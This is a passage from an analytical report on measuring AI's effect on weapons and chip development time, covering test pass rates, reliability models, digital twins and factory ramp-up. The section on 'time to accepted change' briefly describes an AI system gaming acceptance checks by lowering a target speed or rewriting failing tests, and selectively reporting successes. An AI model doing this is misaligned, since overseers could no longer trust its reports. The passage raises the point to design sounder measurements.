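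If the 2027 date holds, Boeing's trainer will have taken about 13 years from concept to initial capability. Even if the celebrated 36 months to first flight had been cut to zero, about ten years would have remained. Digital design may well have contributed to the quick first flight, but Boeing was also free to choose what its competition prototype had to do. There is also no comparable trainer designed by older methods to show how much time the computer models saved.

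### What made Aires Tide fast

The claims for Aires Tide, the nuclear laboratories' AI-designed test vehicle, use at least two different comparisons. NNSA reports a sevenfold saving in time and a fifteenfold saving in cost over "traditional manufacturing". Sandia National Laboratories reports that the teams designed, built and tested several vehicles between October 2025 and March 2026, work that would normally take about two years. Taking five months instead of 24 is a 4.8-fold saving, while a sevenfold saving would require a baseline of 35 months, unless NNSA was comparing only part of the work.

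The cost figures also differ. NNSA administrator Brandon Williams says in War on the Rocks that conventional test vehicles cost $1 million to $2 million each, and he estimates the saving per flight test at "perhaps" tenfold. Neither he nor the agency says whether the ratio includes the cost of supercomputer time.

The measured time here also depends on the choice of start and end dates. One half-scale vehicle was dropped on May 19, about seven and a half months after design began. NNSA counts two successful drops in May, both from 32,000 feet. According to SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, which is based on interviews with the project's leaders, both vehicles were smaller versions and the team recovered one. The vehicles carried shock and vibration sensors and enough control to keep them stable. Aires Tide is meant to measure the heat and vibration that a nuclear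 weapon would experience on its way to a target, but a fall from 32,000 feet produces far less heat than a return from space.

The five months exclude earlier preparation. Williams writes that an industry team spent most of a year installing a commercial AI model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that is cut off from outside networks. Later projects can use the same installation, so not all of that year should count toward the first vehicle's development time. Still, it would be wrong to expect another laboratory to repeat the result in five months without similar preparation.

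The AI did much of the design. Its work covered the vehicle's internal structure, the placement of sensors and power connections, and resistance to heat and stress. Engineers supplied specifications for the vehicle and its payload, and the system generated thousands of options. Simulations on another supercomputer, El Capitan, narrowed these down. Engineers and the AI then refined the remaining designs together, and people made the final choice.

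Daniel Turner, who led Sandia's part of the project, told SIGNAL Media that the team had connected the AI directly to its simulation tools. An engineer could ask for a structure that held the payload in a certain place without overheating, and the AI would run the models, compare the results and offer several solutions. Engineers usually spend most of their time setting up such calculations by hand. Turner singled out an organisational difficulty, which was that laboratories in different places had trouble sharing design files.

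3D printing also saved time. The printer used eight lasers to fuse a nickel alloy powder layer by layer. It made the body as seven pieces, one inside another, in a block 18 inches high that technicians then separated and assembled into an 11-foot cone. Much of the saving came from printing the pieces together rather than one after another. Neither the nesting nor the use of eight lasers depends on who designed the vehicle. Turner said that with standard manufacturing the job "would take us forever", and that companies the team approached could not print the body at the necessary size and speed.

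To separate the effect of AI design from that of printing, an observer would need development times for a vehicle that people designed and a printer built, and for one that AI designed and machinists built. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fine-tuning flight testing* describes what may be an example of the first kind, a printed titanium flight vehicle from the same Kansas City organisation that has flown on a suborbital rocket. Its development time would be a much better comparison than "traditional manufacturing".

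Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that UP Aerospace, a small contractor, carried out a complicated flight-test mission less than 11 months after its contract began. Aires Tide took seven and a half months from its start to its first dated drop, about a third less. The missions were different, and UP Aerospace's was probably harder in some ways, so this rough comparison cannot replace a proper baseline. It does suggest that part of the difference between Aires Tide and a two-year norm comes from using a small, determined team.

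Aires Tide has no design-to-first-article time because it was a concept demonstrator not meant for production. But the evidence shows that a laboratory can go from specifications to a flying scale model in well under a year, with AI doing much of the routine design work.

### Spacecraft in hours

Northrop Grumman's claim for spacecraft covers much less work than its headline suggests. The only measured result in the company's statement, republished by ASDNews (2026), is that an AI model now predicts thruster impingement, the effect of a spacecraft's exhaust on nearby surfaces, in seconds rather than days. Engineers need these predictions when one satellite docks with or services another.

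Conventional simulation calculates how the gas moves and heats whatever it hits. An AI physics model learns from many of these calculations and then estimates the result for a new case without running the full calculation. Northrop Grumman developed its model with the simulation company Flexcompute, using Nvidia software, and says the model speeds up "a key aspect of product development" by a factor of 100.

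The factor of 100 is too small to describe the prediction alone. A day has 86,400 seconds, so cutting the time from days to seconds would make the prediction thousands of times faster. The 100 presumably refers to a longer task that includes the prediction. For the same work, Flexcompute (2026) gives the old duration as months rather than days and says that the model "could" shorten mission preparation by up to 100 times.

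Han Park, the Northrop Grumman vice president responsible for AI in space systems, said that the company was compressing "years into months, months into weeks, and weeks into hours". These are separate improvements, and his remark did not mention any spacecraft designed in hours. A trade article, Chomsky's *Northrop Grumman uses AI to cut spacecraft design time*, made the broader claim that AI was reducing design cycles from years to hours, apparently by joining the two ends of Park's remark.

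Park was more cautious about earlier work on thruster nozzles. He told DefenseScoop that using AI on something as small as a thruster put the company "on a path" to designing larger components or a whole spacecraft. A single conventional simulation can take up to 12 hours, so testing 1,000 nozzle shapes one after another could take up to 500 days. A model that needed three seconds per shape would finish in 50 minutes. That could lead to a better nozzle, because engineers without the model wouldn't wait 500 days and would test far fewer shapes. The calendar saving is smaller because the company still has to run the simulations that train the model, confirm the chosen shape with a full calculation, and then make the nozzle and fire it.

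### Three durations in chip design

Chip designers have used automated tools for decades, and their work divides clearly between software and a factory. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), by an independent researcher, separates three durations that can be confused when a speed-up is reported as a single figure: the time to produce a candidate design, the time to establish that it is acceptable, and the time to make it and see how it behaves. These can overlap, but shortening the first does not shorten the others.

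Engineers describe a digital chip in code that specifies what its circuits do at each tick of a clock. An AI system can write such code in minutes. In Wang's example, an engineer asks an assistant to speed up a slow part of a circuit, and the new version passes all the old tests. A reviewer cannot accept it yet, because it may behave differently after a reset or have moved the slowest path to another part of the chip.

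Vendors report large gains in the first two durations. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, claims that one demonstrated workflow reached validated code up to 50 times faster. Its competitor Cadence claims up to ten times the productivity in selected design and checking tasks, and says one validation loop fell from five weeks to less than a day. None of these figures measures the delivery of a whole chip, and Wang warns against comparing or multiplying them because the tasks, starting points and acceptance standards differ.

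Manufacturing is much slower to change. Making a wafer, the disc of silicon that holds many chips, took about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to 2021 Semiconductor Industry Association figures that Wang cites. Even if Cadence's five-week loop became instantaneous, it would save only five weeks, less than half the average time to make a wafer. Current durations may differ, but the work still involves many physical steps in sequence, with queues between them.

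Computing has sped up some of the preparation for manufacturing. Nvidia, Synopsys and the chipmaker TSMC report calculating masks, the patterned plates used to print circuits onto silicon, 40 to 60 times faster. That speedup does not extend to the machines that use the masks. One industry analysis associates AI with 3% to 5% more throughput from factory equipment in selected uses, but this may not shorten the wait for a particular chip if a different machine is the slowest.

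In Wang's most optimistic scenario for a complete chip project, AI makes writing the design eight times faster, checking it four times faster, physical layout 1.75 times faster, manufacturing 1.1 times faster and testing the finished chip 1.5 times faster. The time to a qualified chip then falls by half. Wang chose the stage durations and speed-ups himself, so this is a sensitivity test rather than a forecast, but it is still useful because it allows for AI improving every stage.

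A larger gain could come from making fewer mistakes before manufacturing. Most chip projects need more than one attempt to produce working silicon, according to one industry survey. Suppose an error found in the finished chip delays the project by 20 weeks, and four weeks of extra checking lowers the probability of such an error from 60% to 30%. The expected delay from errors falls from 12 weeks to six, so the extra checking saves two weeks overall. An AI system that lengthened the design stage in this way could still shorten the total time to delivery.

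Quick iteration in hardware also predates AI agents. Wang cites an account of chips based on the open RISC-V instruction set, in which researchers over five years sent eleven designs to be manufactured, or one about every five and a half months. They relied on reusable design generators and frequent integration. A vendor that credits AI for fast chip development needs to beat teams like this one, as well as the slow conventional project usually used as the baseline.

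### Time to accepted change

Much engineering consists of changing existing designs, so Wang proposes measuring "time to accepted change." The clock starts once someone has requested a change and the conditions for accepting it are ready. It stops when the revised design meets all of those conditions, with evidence that applies to the current version. The conditions include the requirements, the assumptions about how the product will be used, the necessary checks and who can approve the result.

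An AI system must not be able to alter those conditions to get a pass. Otherwise it could appear to fix a timing problem by lowering the chip's target speed, or rewrite a failing test until the design passed. If the target needs to change, a person should approve that separately, and timing should start again as a new task. Wang would also keep unsuccessful attempts in the results, because a system that finishes one change in ten quickly and fails at the rest would look excellent if its developers reported only the successes. The acceptance rate, human effort, cost and later defects should be reported alongside the duration.

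The result depends heavily on how much old evidence a change invalidates. The size of the edit is a poor guide to this, because a one-line edit to a widely connected signal can disrupt timing across a chip, while a long rewrite may leave the chip's proven behaviour intact. Wang illustrates the effect with invented durations in arbitrary units. In the table, an AI system writes the change 20 times faster, and tracking which evidence is still valid takes four units.

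| Case | Writing the change | Review | Repeating checks | Tracking evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 10 | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Faster writing only | 1 | 10 | 70 | 0 | 81 |
| Faster writing, with three-quarters of the checks still valid | 1 | 10 | 17.5 | 4 | 32.5 |
| Faster writing, with no checks still valid | 1 | 10 | 70 | 4 | 85 |

Faster writing alone raises the speed by a factor of 1.23. Reusing most of the evidence raises that factor to about 3.1. If the change affects everything, the tracking takes time and saves none. Real projects would also have to make up for the work of setting up the system, which may not show up in a demonstration of one well-chosen change. Wang has tested the tracking on artificial records but has not yet shown that it saves time on real chips.

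Partial inspection under AS9102 works on the same principle. If a manufacturer moves one hole in a missile's bracket, it may need to measure only that hole and the parts that fit it. Changing the missile's outer shape could require new wind-tunnel tests, flights and inspections of most of the airframe. An AI system that accounts for this difference could look for the version of a change that keeps the most existing test and inspection results valid, even if another version performs slightly better.

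The measure suits weapons that have to adapt to an enemy's jamming or decoys. If a missile needed a different antenna, the time would be measured from when the air force agreed on the new performance and the required tests to when it accepted a missile with the new antenna from the production line. A government could record these times now, several times a year, for ordinary changes to existing weapons instead of waiting a decade for the next major programme to finish. If AI cut the redesign from six weeks to a day but the accepted change still took nine months, the dates would show where the rest of the time had gone.

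## Test failures and qualification

Failed tests may account for much of the delay when a redesign takes a day but getting the change accepted takes nine months. After a failure, engineers have to find the fault and change the design, technicians have to build another unit, and the programme has to wait for another slot on the test range. If AI produced designs that passed sooner, a programme would need fewer prototypes and less range time. Observers can count both, so test records may be the best evidence of whether better design saves physical work.

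### How the pass rate sets the number of attempts

If each attempt at a test passes with probability q, regardless of earlier results, the expected number of attempts, E, is 1/q. The team always makes a first attempt, and with probability 1 − q that attempt fails and the team has to start again, so E = 1 + (1 − q)E.

If q, the chance that an attempt passes, is 0.25, a team should expect to make four attempts. If each takes four months, including the redesign and the new prototype, testing lasts 16 months on average. Raising q to 0.5 cuts the average to two attempts and eight months, even though no factory or test range works faster. Speeding up the redesign would save less. If the redesign takes one of the four months, making it instant would only cut the average from 16 months to 12.

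A higher pass rate also makes very long delays rarer. At a pass rate of 0.25, one programme in ten would still not have passed after eight attempts, or 32 months, compared with one in 256 at 0.5.

The formula exaggerates the benefit for a team that learns from its failures. Suppose q starts at 0.25 and rises by 0.25 after each failure. The team then needs 2.2 attempts on average, or about nine months. If q starts at 0.5 and rises at the same pace, the team needs six and a half months. The better initial design therefore saves a little over two months, rather than the eight the formula gives. An observer should record both the first-pass success rate (the share of designs that pass at the first attempt) and how the pass rate changes on later attempts.

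Either figure takes many tests to measure. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a pass rate of 0.25 from one of 0.5 takes nearly 60 attempts at each rate. An expensive missile may fly only a few times a year, so an observer would have to combine results from many programmes or rely on cheaper tests of components.

### Reliability growth

A missile flight passes or fails, but a radar or vehicle engine runs for thousands of hours and may fail many times. For such equipment, engineers track how the failures become less frequent as they fix the causes. A common tool is the Crow-AMSAA model, which takes its name from the statistician Larry Crow and the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity. It gives the expected number of failures N after t hours of testing as

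N(t) = λt^β

The parameter λ sets the scale, and β shows whether the equipment is improving. The failure rate is constant when β is 1, falls when β is below 1, and rises when β is above 1. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the model is a straight line with slope β, so engineers can estimate β by plotting their test records.

Suppose a radar has failed 40 times in 1,000 hours, and β is 0.6. Dividing the hours by the failures gives a cumulative mean time between failures of 25 hours, but that average includes early failures whose causes the engineers have since fixed. The current failure rate is the slope of N(t), which is λβt^(β − 1), or βN(t)/t. Here that is 0.024 failures an hour, so the current mean time between failures is about 42 hours.

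Engineers can use the same model to estimate how much testing remains. If the buyer requires 100 hours between failures, the radar will need about 8,900 hours of testing in total at a β of 0.6. It would need only about 2,200 hours if β were 0.4 and the first 1,000 hours had still produced 40 failures. AI could lower β by helping engineers find the causes of failures sooner, and could lower λ by removing faults before testing begins. If λ were halved and β stayed at 0.6, the radar would have 20 failures in the first 1,000 hours and would meet the requirement after about 1,600 hours.

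These projections hold only if test conditions stay similar. If the team moves the radar from a laboratory to a desert, failures may increase sharply and the estimated β may rise even though the design has improved.

Poor reliability can hold back a weapon that otherwise performs well. The US Navy's new NGJ-MB radar jammer matched or outperformed its predecessor against the threats on open-air ranges, according to FlightGlobal's account of a Pentagon test report. The testers still judged it unsuitable for operational missions, mainly because of its poor reliability.

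### Why raw failure counts mislead

A rise in test failures can be a good sign. If AI lets a team fly its first prototype after six months instead of 12, the prototype will probably be less mature and fail more often, but the team may still finish sooner. A team may also choose harder tests, or run an engine until it breaks to learn how much margin it has. Conversely, a team that wants a clean record can test late and under mild conditions.

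Test failures also depend on what a programme promised beforehand. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compares testing to a "canary in the coal mine" because it exposes plans that were unrealistic from the start. Programmes often assume that a weapon will do well in tests, and when it doesn't, costs rise and schedules slip. More realistic requirements would reduce such failures without any improvement in engineering.

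Failure counts can also fall because fewer people are looking. Since May 2025 the Pentagon has cut nearly 100 civilian posts at its Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The remaining staff oversee more programmes, some in fields they don't know well. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO warned troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

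In November 2025 the defence secretary ordered less test oversight and simpler test requirements. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes plans to use data from contractors' own tests and from early operations, so that government testers repeat less work. This could eliminate many test flights, and an observer who overlooked the new policy might attribute the reduction to AI.

A fair comparison needs the same test, the same severity and the same design maturity:

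- The same test means the same pass mark, the same number of chances and the same rule for excluding attempts spoiled by, say, a broken range camera.
- The same severity means similar distances, temperatures, jamming and targets. Observers should also separate minor failures, such as a leaking seal, from the loss of a missile.
- The same design maturity means comparing attempts at the same stage, such as the first flight of a complete missile, between designs that reuse about as much from older weapons.

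With these held constant, the most useful figure is the number of physical tests per approved design, alongside the number of serious defects that appear after approval. If a programme halved its test flights and failures in service then doubled, troops would be finding some of the defects that testing used to catch.

### First-silicon success

Chip design has the longest public record of first-pass success rates. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, surveys the industry every two years with the Wilson Research Group. Respondents report how many versions of a chip their project had to manufacture before production. First-silicon success is the share of projects that needed only one.

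In Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), the first-silicon success rate was 14%, the lowest in two decades. Harry Foster, who leads the study, told Semiconductor Engineering that 75% of projects were behind schedule. According to Foster's announcement of the next edition, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), the first-silicon success rate is 5%.

| Edition | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule | Source of respondents |
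|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier norm | about 30% | about two-thirds | industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% | industry lists |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% | outside sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | most | outside sample provider |

The last column matters because a new group of respondents can change the answers. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that the study stopped recruiting from industry lists in 2024 and began using a provider that screened people for relevant experience. Part of the fall from 24% to 14% may come from this change. The fall from 14% to 5% is more reliable, although more respondents skipped some questions in 2024. The 2026 figure comes from 320 people working on custom chips, so 5% is about 16 projects. If the respondents were a random sample, the true share would probably be between 3% and 8%.

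Over the same period, AI became common in this work. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of respondents report using AI or machine learning beyond pilot projects to check their designs, but only 9.0% have integrated it broadly. These figures include older machine-learning methods as well as generative AI. Respondents most often name higher productivity and faster debugging as benefits.

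So AI has not raised the first-pass rate enough to outweigh whatever is lowering it. AI may still have helped, because the rate might have fallen further without it. Foster warns against any single explanation and points out that more chips now combine several kinds of processor with embedded software and have to meet safety and security requirements. The sample also has an unusually large share of processors and AI accelerators, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*.

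Comparing similar chips designed with and without AI would be more informative, but the survey is too small for that. If 9% of the 320 custom-chip projects had integrated AI broadly, that would be about 29 projects, and at a 5% success rate only one or two would have worked the first time.

Putting a first-pass rate straight into the 1/q formula overstates the number of attempts a chip needs. A q of 0.05 would imply 20 attempts, but each new version corrects errors that engineers found in the last one, so later attempts are much more likely to succeed.

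### Recent weapons tests

Public data on weapons tests are much scarcer. The Navy's AARGM-ER missile, which homes in on enemy radars, was tested three times against simulated air defences in the fiscal year ending September 2025. FlightGlobal reports that one test succeeded. One success in three is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 90%. DOT&E's *AARGM-ER* calls the data insufficient for even a preliminary assessment, and says the missile's new components have not yet worked together from launch to impact at the required range.

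The Navy still plans to declare initial operational capability early in fiscal 2027, before DOT&E expects formal operational tests to begin. GAO's 12-year average counts time only up to that milestone, so a programme can lower the average by postponing tests until afterward.

The Air Force's air-launched hypersonic missile, designed to fly at more than five times the speed of sound, illustrates how long testing can last after a design is nearly complete. According to DOT&E's *ARRW*, the missile passed its critical design review in February 2020. Its booster was flown in fiscal 2021 and 2022, and the complete missile from fiscal 2022 to 2024, so the last flight came at least three and a half years after the review. The programme has since finished its prototype testing. A better design would have shortened testing mainly by reducing the number of flights needed.

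The Army's Dark Eagle hypersonic missile made its first successful end-to-end flight with its ground launcher in December 2024. DOT&E's *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* lists an operational assessment planned for July to September 2026, at least 19 months later.

Some weapons do pass, such as the GBU-57 bunker-busting bomb. The Air Force dropped 14 of them on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. DOT&E reported that they guided accurately and functioned as intended, then removed the bomb from its oversight list, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. If all 14 worked, the true success rate is very likely above 80%. This is stronger evidence than most test programmes can produce, but it came from combat use of a finished weapon.

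Manufacturers can also deliver products before they are qualified. By the end of September 2025, Lockheed Martin had delivered 158 F-35 fighters with new computer hardware. DOT&E found that none was combat-capable, although a count of accepted aircraft would have included all of them. The new software was unstable, so the government and the company had agreed on a reduced version that disabled some combat functions.

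None of these programmes shows an effect of AI, but their dates and pass rates can serve as a baseline. That baseline has become harder to find because DOT&E removed the links to annual reports going back 25 years, according to the watchdog group POGO. POGO now keeps its own archive of the reports.

### Few programmes test digital prototypes

If simulation were replacing physical tests on a large scale, programmes would be testing complete digital prototypes, but few US weapon programmes are. For its July 2026 assessment, GAO asked 48 of them about their use of digital tools. Only four were testing, or planned to test, a complete digital prototype in a simulated operational environment. By contrast, at least 30 had tested, or planned to test, a complete physical prototype in real operating conditions, out of 41 to which that question applied. Most of the seven to which it did not apply operate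 in space.

Four of the 48 programmes also have or plan a full digital twin, a model of the whole system that, unlike an ordinary simulation, updates automatically with data from the real one. The Navy's MQ-25 tanker drone has a model that its manufacturers update every three months, and the programme plans to automate the updates. Another four programmes are building or planning models without real-time data.

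A digital twin could improve testing because engineers would correct the model after each flight and use the corrected model to help choose the next one. Only five of the 41 programmes plan to connect their physical prototype to a full digital twin or to a digital thread, a continuous record that links design, manufacturing and test data. The managers of one of the five, the Army's XM30 infantry vehicle, intend to feed all their physical test results into its twin before they test production vehicles.

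The Navy plans to use digital twins to reduce its reliance on physical prototypes for its next attack submarine, SSN(X). A reduction would be direct evidence of physical work avoided, but checking it would require the Navy to state how many prototypes it would otherwise have built.

Programme offices told GAO that digital twins require large early spending on software, hardware and specialists. Manufacturers may own the necessary data, and classified programmes often run on networks that don't connect to others. Better AI might help to build the models, but it can't settle who owns the data. GAO found in 2025 that the Pentagon's test policies mostly leave out digital twins and repeated cycles of testing for the programmes that account for most weapons spending.

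### What simulation can and cannot replace

The case for simulation is strong where live tests are impossible. No test range can reproduce a large modern air defence, with hundreds of radars, missiles and jammers operating together. F-35 testers used the Joint Simulation Environment, where pilots fly simulated missions, to present pilots with dense threats they couldn't have met on an open-air range. DOT&E called the facility's development critical to an adequate evaluation of the aircraft. Simulation also avoids some of the cost and danger of live fire and keeps secret tactics hidden.

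Simulation can also reduce the number of test flights by catching bad designs before anyone builds them. In the earlier example, 25 of every 100 designs pass. To raise the pass rate to 50%, a simulation has to reject two-thirds of the designs that would fail, or 50 of the 75, and none that would pass. If half of all failures have causes that the simulation leaves out, such as poor welding or an unexpected interaction between parts, the pass rate cannot rise above 40%. At 40%, the expected testing time falls from 16 months to ten, compared with eight at 50%.

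The main objection to simulation is that a model needs data from the regime being tested. This matters most for AI surrogates, such as the kind Northrop Grumman trained for its thrusters. A surrogate trained only on missiles flying at Mach 2 or 3 has little basis for predicting one at Mach 6, where heat can damage the skin and alter the surrounding air. A physics-based simulation can go further beyond its data, but engineers still have to check its assumptions about materials, turbulence and heat. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* asks for long overland flight corridors partly to collect data for validating simulations of hypersonic missiles.

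Enemy weapons are harder still to model, because the testers don't own them. DOT&E says rival states are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated, detailed models of them. Intelligence agencies had validated only two threat models for recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes. More computing power would let engineers run those two models many more times, but it wouldn't show them how other missiles behave.

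Agreement between models can also be misleading. Wang, writing about chips, warns that several AI systems may share training data or the same mistaken specification. If one system designs a missile and another writes the simulation, both may use too high a melting point for a seal. Wang therefore wants independently written requirements and different methods of checking, because repeating a flawed check with more models gives no more reason to trust the result.

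Even good checks on each part can miss a fault in the whole. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how a finished product can fail even when every block of its chip is correct and the software starts up in emulation. The cause may be an interaction between power, software and workload that nobody had specified. A missile has similar interactions, which also involve vibration and weather.

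The two sides disagree mainly over how many physical tests are enough. Few people on either side want to abolish physical tests or simulations, and DOT&E wants more simulation, provided that testers keep comparing the simulations' predictions with physical results. The right number of tests probably depends on how new the weapon is. A few flights may confirm the model for a missile with a slightly larger fuel tank, because it stays close to conditions that engineers have already measured, while a new type of hypersonic glider does not. If this is right, AI should reduce flights for variants of existing weapons before it does so for new types.

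To test that, a study of an AI surrogate would have to report physical tests avoided as well as simulation time saved. Northrop Grumman's announcement about its thruster model gives the time saved on predictions but not the number of test firings avoided. A convincing study would take two groups of similar parts, qualify one by the usual tests and the other with the surrogate, and hold both to the same standard. The surrogate might cut the firings needed per part from ten to four, for example, and the researchers would then follow both groups in service to see whether the second failed more often. They should also record the surrogate's predictions before each firing, because they could otherwise adjust the model afterward to match the result.

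### Test-range capacity

A higher pass rate has the same effect as a larger test range. The range in the earlier queueing example can fly 12 missiles a month. If a quarter of them pass, it approves three designs a month. If half pass, it approves six, without any new equipment.

Adding test capacity takes years. The Missile Defense Agency relies on two ageing ships, Pacific Tracker and Pacific Collector, to follow its test missiles, and DOT&E considers them essential for flight tests in all the agency's programmes. Congress provided $530 million in fiscal 2025, which covers one replacement and part of the other. The agency expects the new ships to be fully operational in fiscal 2030 and 2031, so even an urgent buildup that began in 2027 might have to depend on the old ones for several years.

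Airspace also limits testing. DOT&E reports that both American and enemy weapons now far outrange the space available at open-air ranges. Expanding that space requires agreement with the Federal Aviation Administration and industry, so the delay is institutional rather than a shortage of machines. Realistic targets are scarce too, and testers can't prove that a new interceptor works against a threat they can't imitate. The Navy needs a mobile target that behaves like a diesel-electric submarine, and the Missile Defense Agency flew a hypersonic target in a test mission for the first time only in fiscal 2025.

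AI could still help an existing range do more. DOT&E wants automated, real-time collection and analysis of test data. If engineers wait three weeks for results before they approve the next flight, overnight analysis would shorten each cycle by almost three weeks, even at the same pass rate. An observer could detect this from the interval between flights of the same missile. To distinguish faster analysis from a better design or a bigger range, the observer would also need the number of flights per month, the share that pass and the wait for a range slot.

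## Factory ramp durations

A missile that has passed its tests still needs a factory that can make it in quantity. Companies announce the groundbreaking, the opening and the first unit, but a buildup depends on when the line reaches its planned rate. Time to rate should run from the decision to build or expand until the plant has made accepted deliveries at that rate for three consecutive months. One month is not enough, because a plant can reach the rate briefly by working overtime or finishing units it had set aside.

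### Six steps from decision to full rate

| Step | It ends when | What AI could shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and building | the building is ready for machines | layout and construction planning | groundwork, concrete, power connections |
| Equipment delivery | the last essential machine arrives | specifications and supplier comparisons | the machine makers' own queues |
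| Installation | the machines run together | work schedules and control software | lifting, wiring and calibration |
| Process qualification | trial parts repeatedly meet the requirements | choice of trials, fault diagnosis | making, curing and inspecting each batch |
| First unit | the buyer accepts it | tracing the cause of a poor fit | suppliers' parts and acceptance tests |
| Sustained planned rate | deliveries stay at the planned rate for three months | scheduling, maintenance, yield learning | the slowest machine or supplier |

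AI could help at every step, mostly with planning and analysis. Software can simulate thousands of floor layouts and pick one in which parts travel less and fewer workstations sit idle. It can reschedule jobs when a delivery is late, and diagnose faults by comparing a machine's vibration and temperature with records of earlier breakdowns. Yield learning, the gradual rise in the share of units that pass inspection, depends on finding which settings cause rejects, which AI may be good at.

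In a hypothetical factory, planners take three months to settle the layout and order the machines. The machines take 14 months to arrive, and builders finish the building in the first 12 of those. Installation then takes three months, process qualification and the first unit take four, and the climb to full rate takes eight, so the time to rate is 32 months. If AI cuts the layout and ordering to one month, installation to two, qualification and the first unit to three, and the climb to five, the total falls to 25 months, a saving of about a fifth. The wait for machines, still 14 months, makes up more than half of the new total.

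Finishing the building faster would save no time here, because it is ready before the machines arrive. Halving the machines' delivery time in the original plan would save only two months, because the machines would then arrive before the building was ready. The two months saved on layout shorten the whole schedule by two months, because the planners can order the machines that much sooner.

To make a solid rocket motor, the manufacturer mixes propellant, pours it into a motor case and keeps it warm in an oven until it hardens, or cures. If a plant's oven holds 20 motors and curing takes ten days, the plant can cure at most 60 motors in a 30-day month, however good its scheduling software is. If 80% pass inspection, the plant has 48 good motors, and raising the pass rate to 95% would give it 57. To get past 60, it needs another oven or a propellant that cures faster. AI might help chemists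 find such a propellant, but the new motor would have to go through qualification. Curing also slows yield learning, because engineers who change a setting have to wait ten days to see the result.

### Wright's law

Workers and engineers get better at making a product as they make more of it. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of an aircraft fell as production increased. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed share, called the learning rate, with each doubling of cumulative output. If the first unit costs c₁ and the learning rate is L, the nth unit costs

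c(n) = c₁ · n^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − L)

At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32. If the first missile takes 1,000 hours of labour, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the hundredth about 227.

AI could raise a factory's learning rate, or reduce the hours for the first missile by making the design easier to build. Making more missiles also lowers the hours for each new one, even if the learning rate stays the same. The table compares four invented factories after a year of production. The last three report about the same hours for their latest missile.

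| Factory | Hours for first unit | Learning rate | Units built | Hours for latest unit | Hours for 100th unit | Hours for 400th unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 20% | 100 | 227 | 227 | 145 |
| More output | 1,000 | 20% | 400 | 145 | 227 | 145 |
| Faster learning | 1,000 | 25% | 100 | 148 | 148 | 83 |
| Easier design | 640 | 20% | 100 | 145 | 145 | 93 |

On a plot of labour hours per unit against calendar date, the last three factories appear to have improved equally. Comparing hours at the 100th unit shows that the factory with more output has learned no faster than the ordinary one. Comparing the 100th and 400th units then distinguishes faster learning from an easier design, because hours fall by 44% between those units with faster learning and by 36% with an easier design. Labour hours are a better measure than dollars here because inflation and bulk discounts also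 change prices.

A steep early fall in labor hours per unit is normal at a new plant. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative output cuts those hours by the same percentage, and the early doublings happen quickly. A line that makes 50 missiles a month goes from its 50th to its 100th in one month, but needs 20 months to go from its 1,000th to its 2,000th. Wright's law doesn't establish what causes the improvement. If output grows by a steady percentage every year, cumulative output and time rise together, so the data can't show whether practice or better tools lowered the cost.

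Reducing the labour hours per missile raises output only if labour is the constraint. With 14,500 hours of labour a month, a factory could build about 64 missiles at 227 hours each, or 100 at 145. If its oven can cure only 60 motors a month, it will deliver no more than 60 missiles in either case.

### How fast factories grow without advanced AI

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, April 2026) gives reference values for ordinary ramps. It estimates that a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, and that six to nine months is realistic if demand is massive and funding is unlimited. An equivalent project takes two years or more in most Western countries, but converting an existing car plant in the United States takes six to ten months. Ford, for example, converted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to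 ten months.

Most of these durations end before the factory reaches its planned production rate. Tesla's Shanghai factory, one of Denain and Rivière's better examples, went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. That excludes the time from the decision to build to groundbreaking and from trial production to full output, so Tesla's time to rate was longer.

Denain and Rivière also looked at how production changed after sudden rises in demand. Their table gives output's annual growth factor before and after the shock. The last column here divides the second factor by the first.

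| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

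They conclude from the most comparable cases that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. The multiplier for rubber, which started from almost nothing, is far above that range, and the multiplier for drones is below it. The multiplier applies to the growth factor, not the percentage growth rate. If a missile's output has been growing by 10% a year, its growth factor is 1.1, and a shock would raise that to between about 1.5 and 2.4.

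These shocks are the baseline for detecting an AI effect because a military buildup would also be a demand shock. The government would place large orders, companies would add shifts and convert plants, and officials would give weapons priority for materials. All of this happened in the 1940s without AI. So if output of that missile doubled in a year, large orders alone could explain it. Growth of more than 2.4 times would justify looking for an AI effect, although synthetic rubber grew faster than that. AI could also contribute substantially to growth within the ordinary range, but growth figures alone would not be enough to detect it. Denain and Rivière are unsure whether their cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots, and a similar doubt applies to missiles.

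### Hadrian's submarine plant

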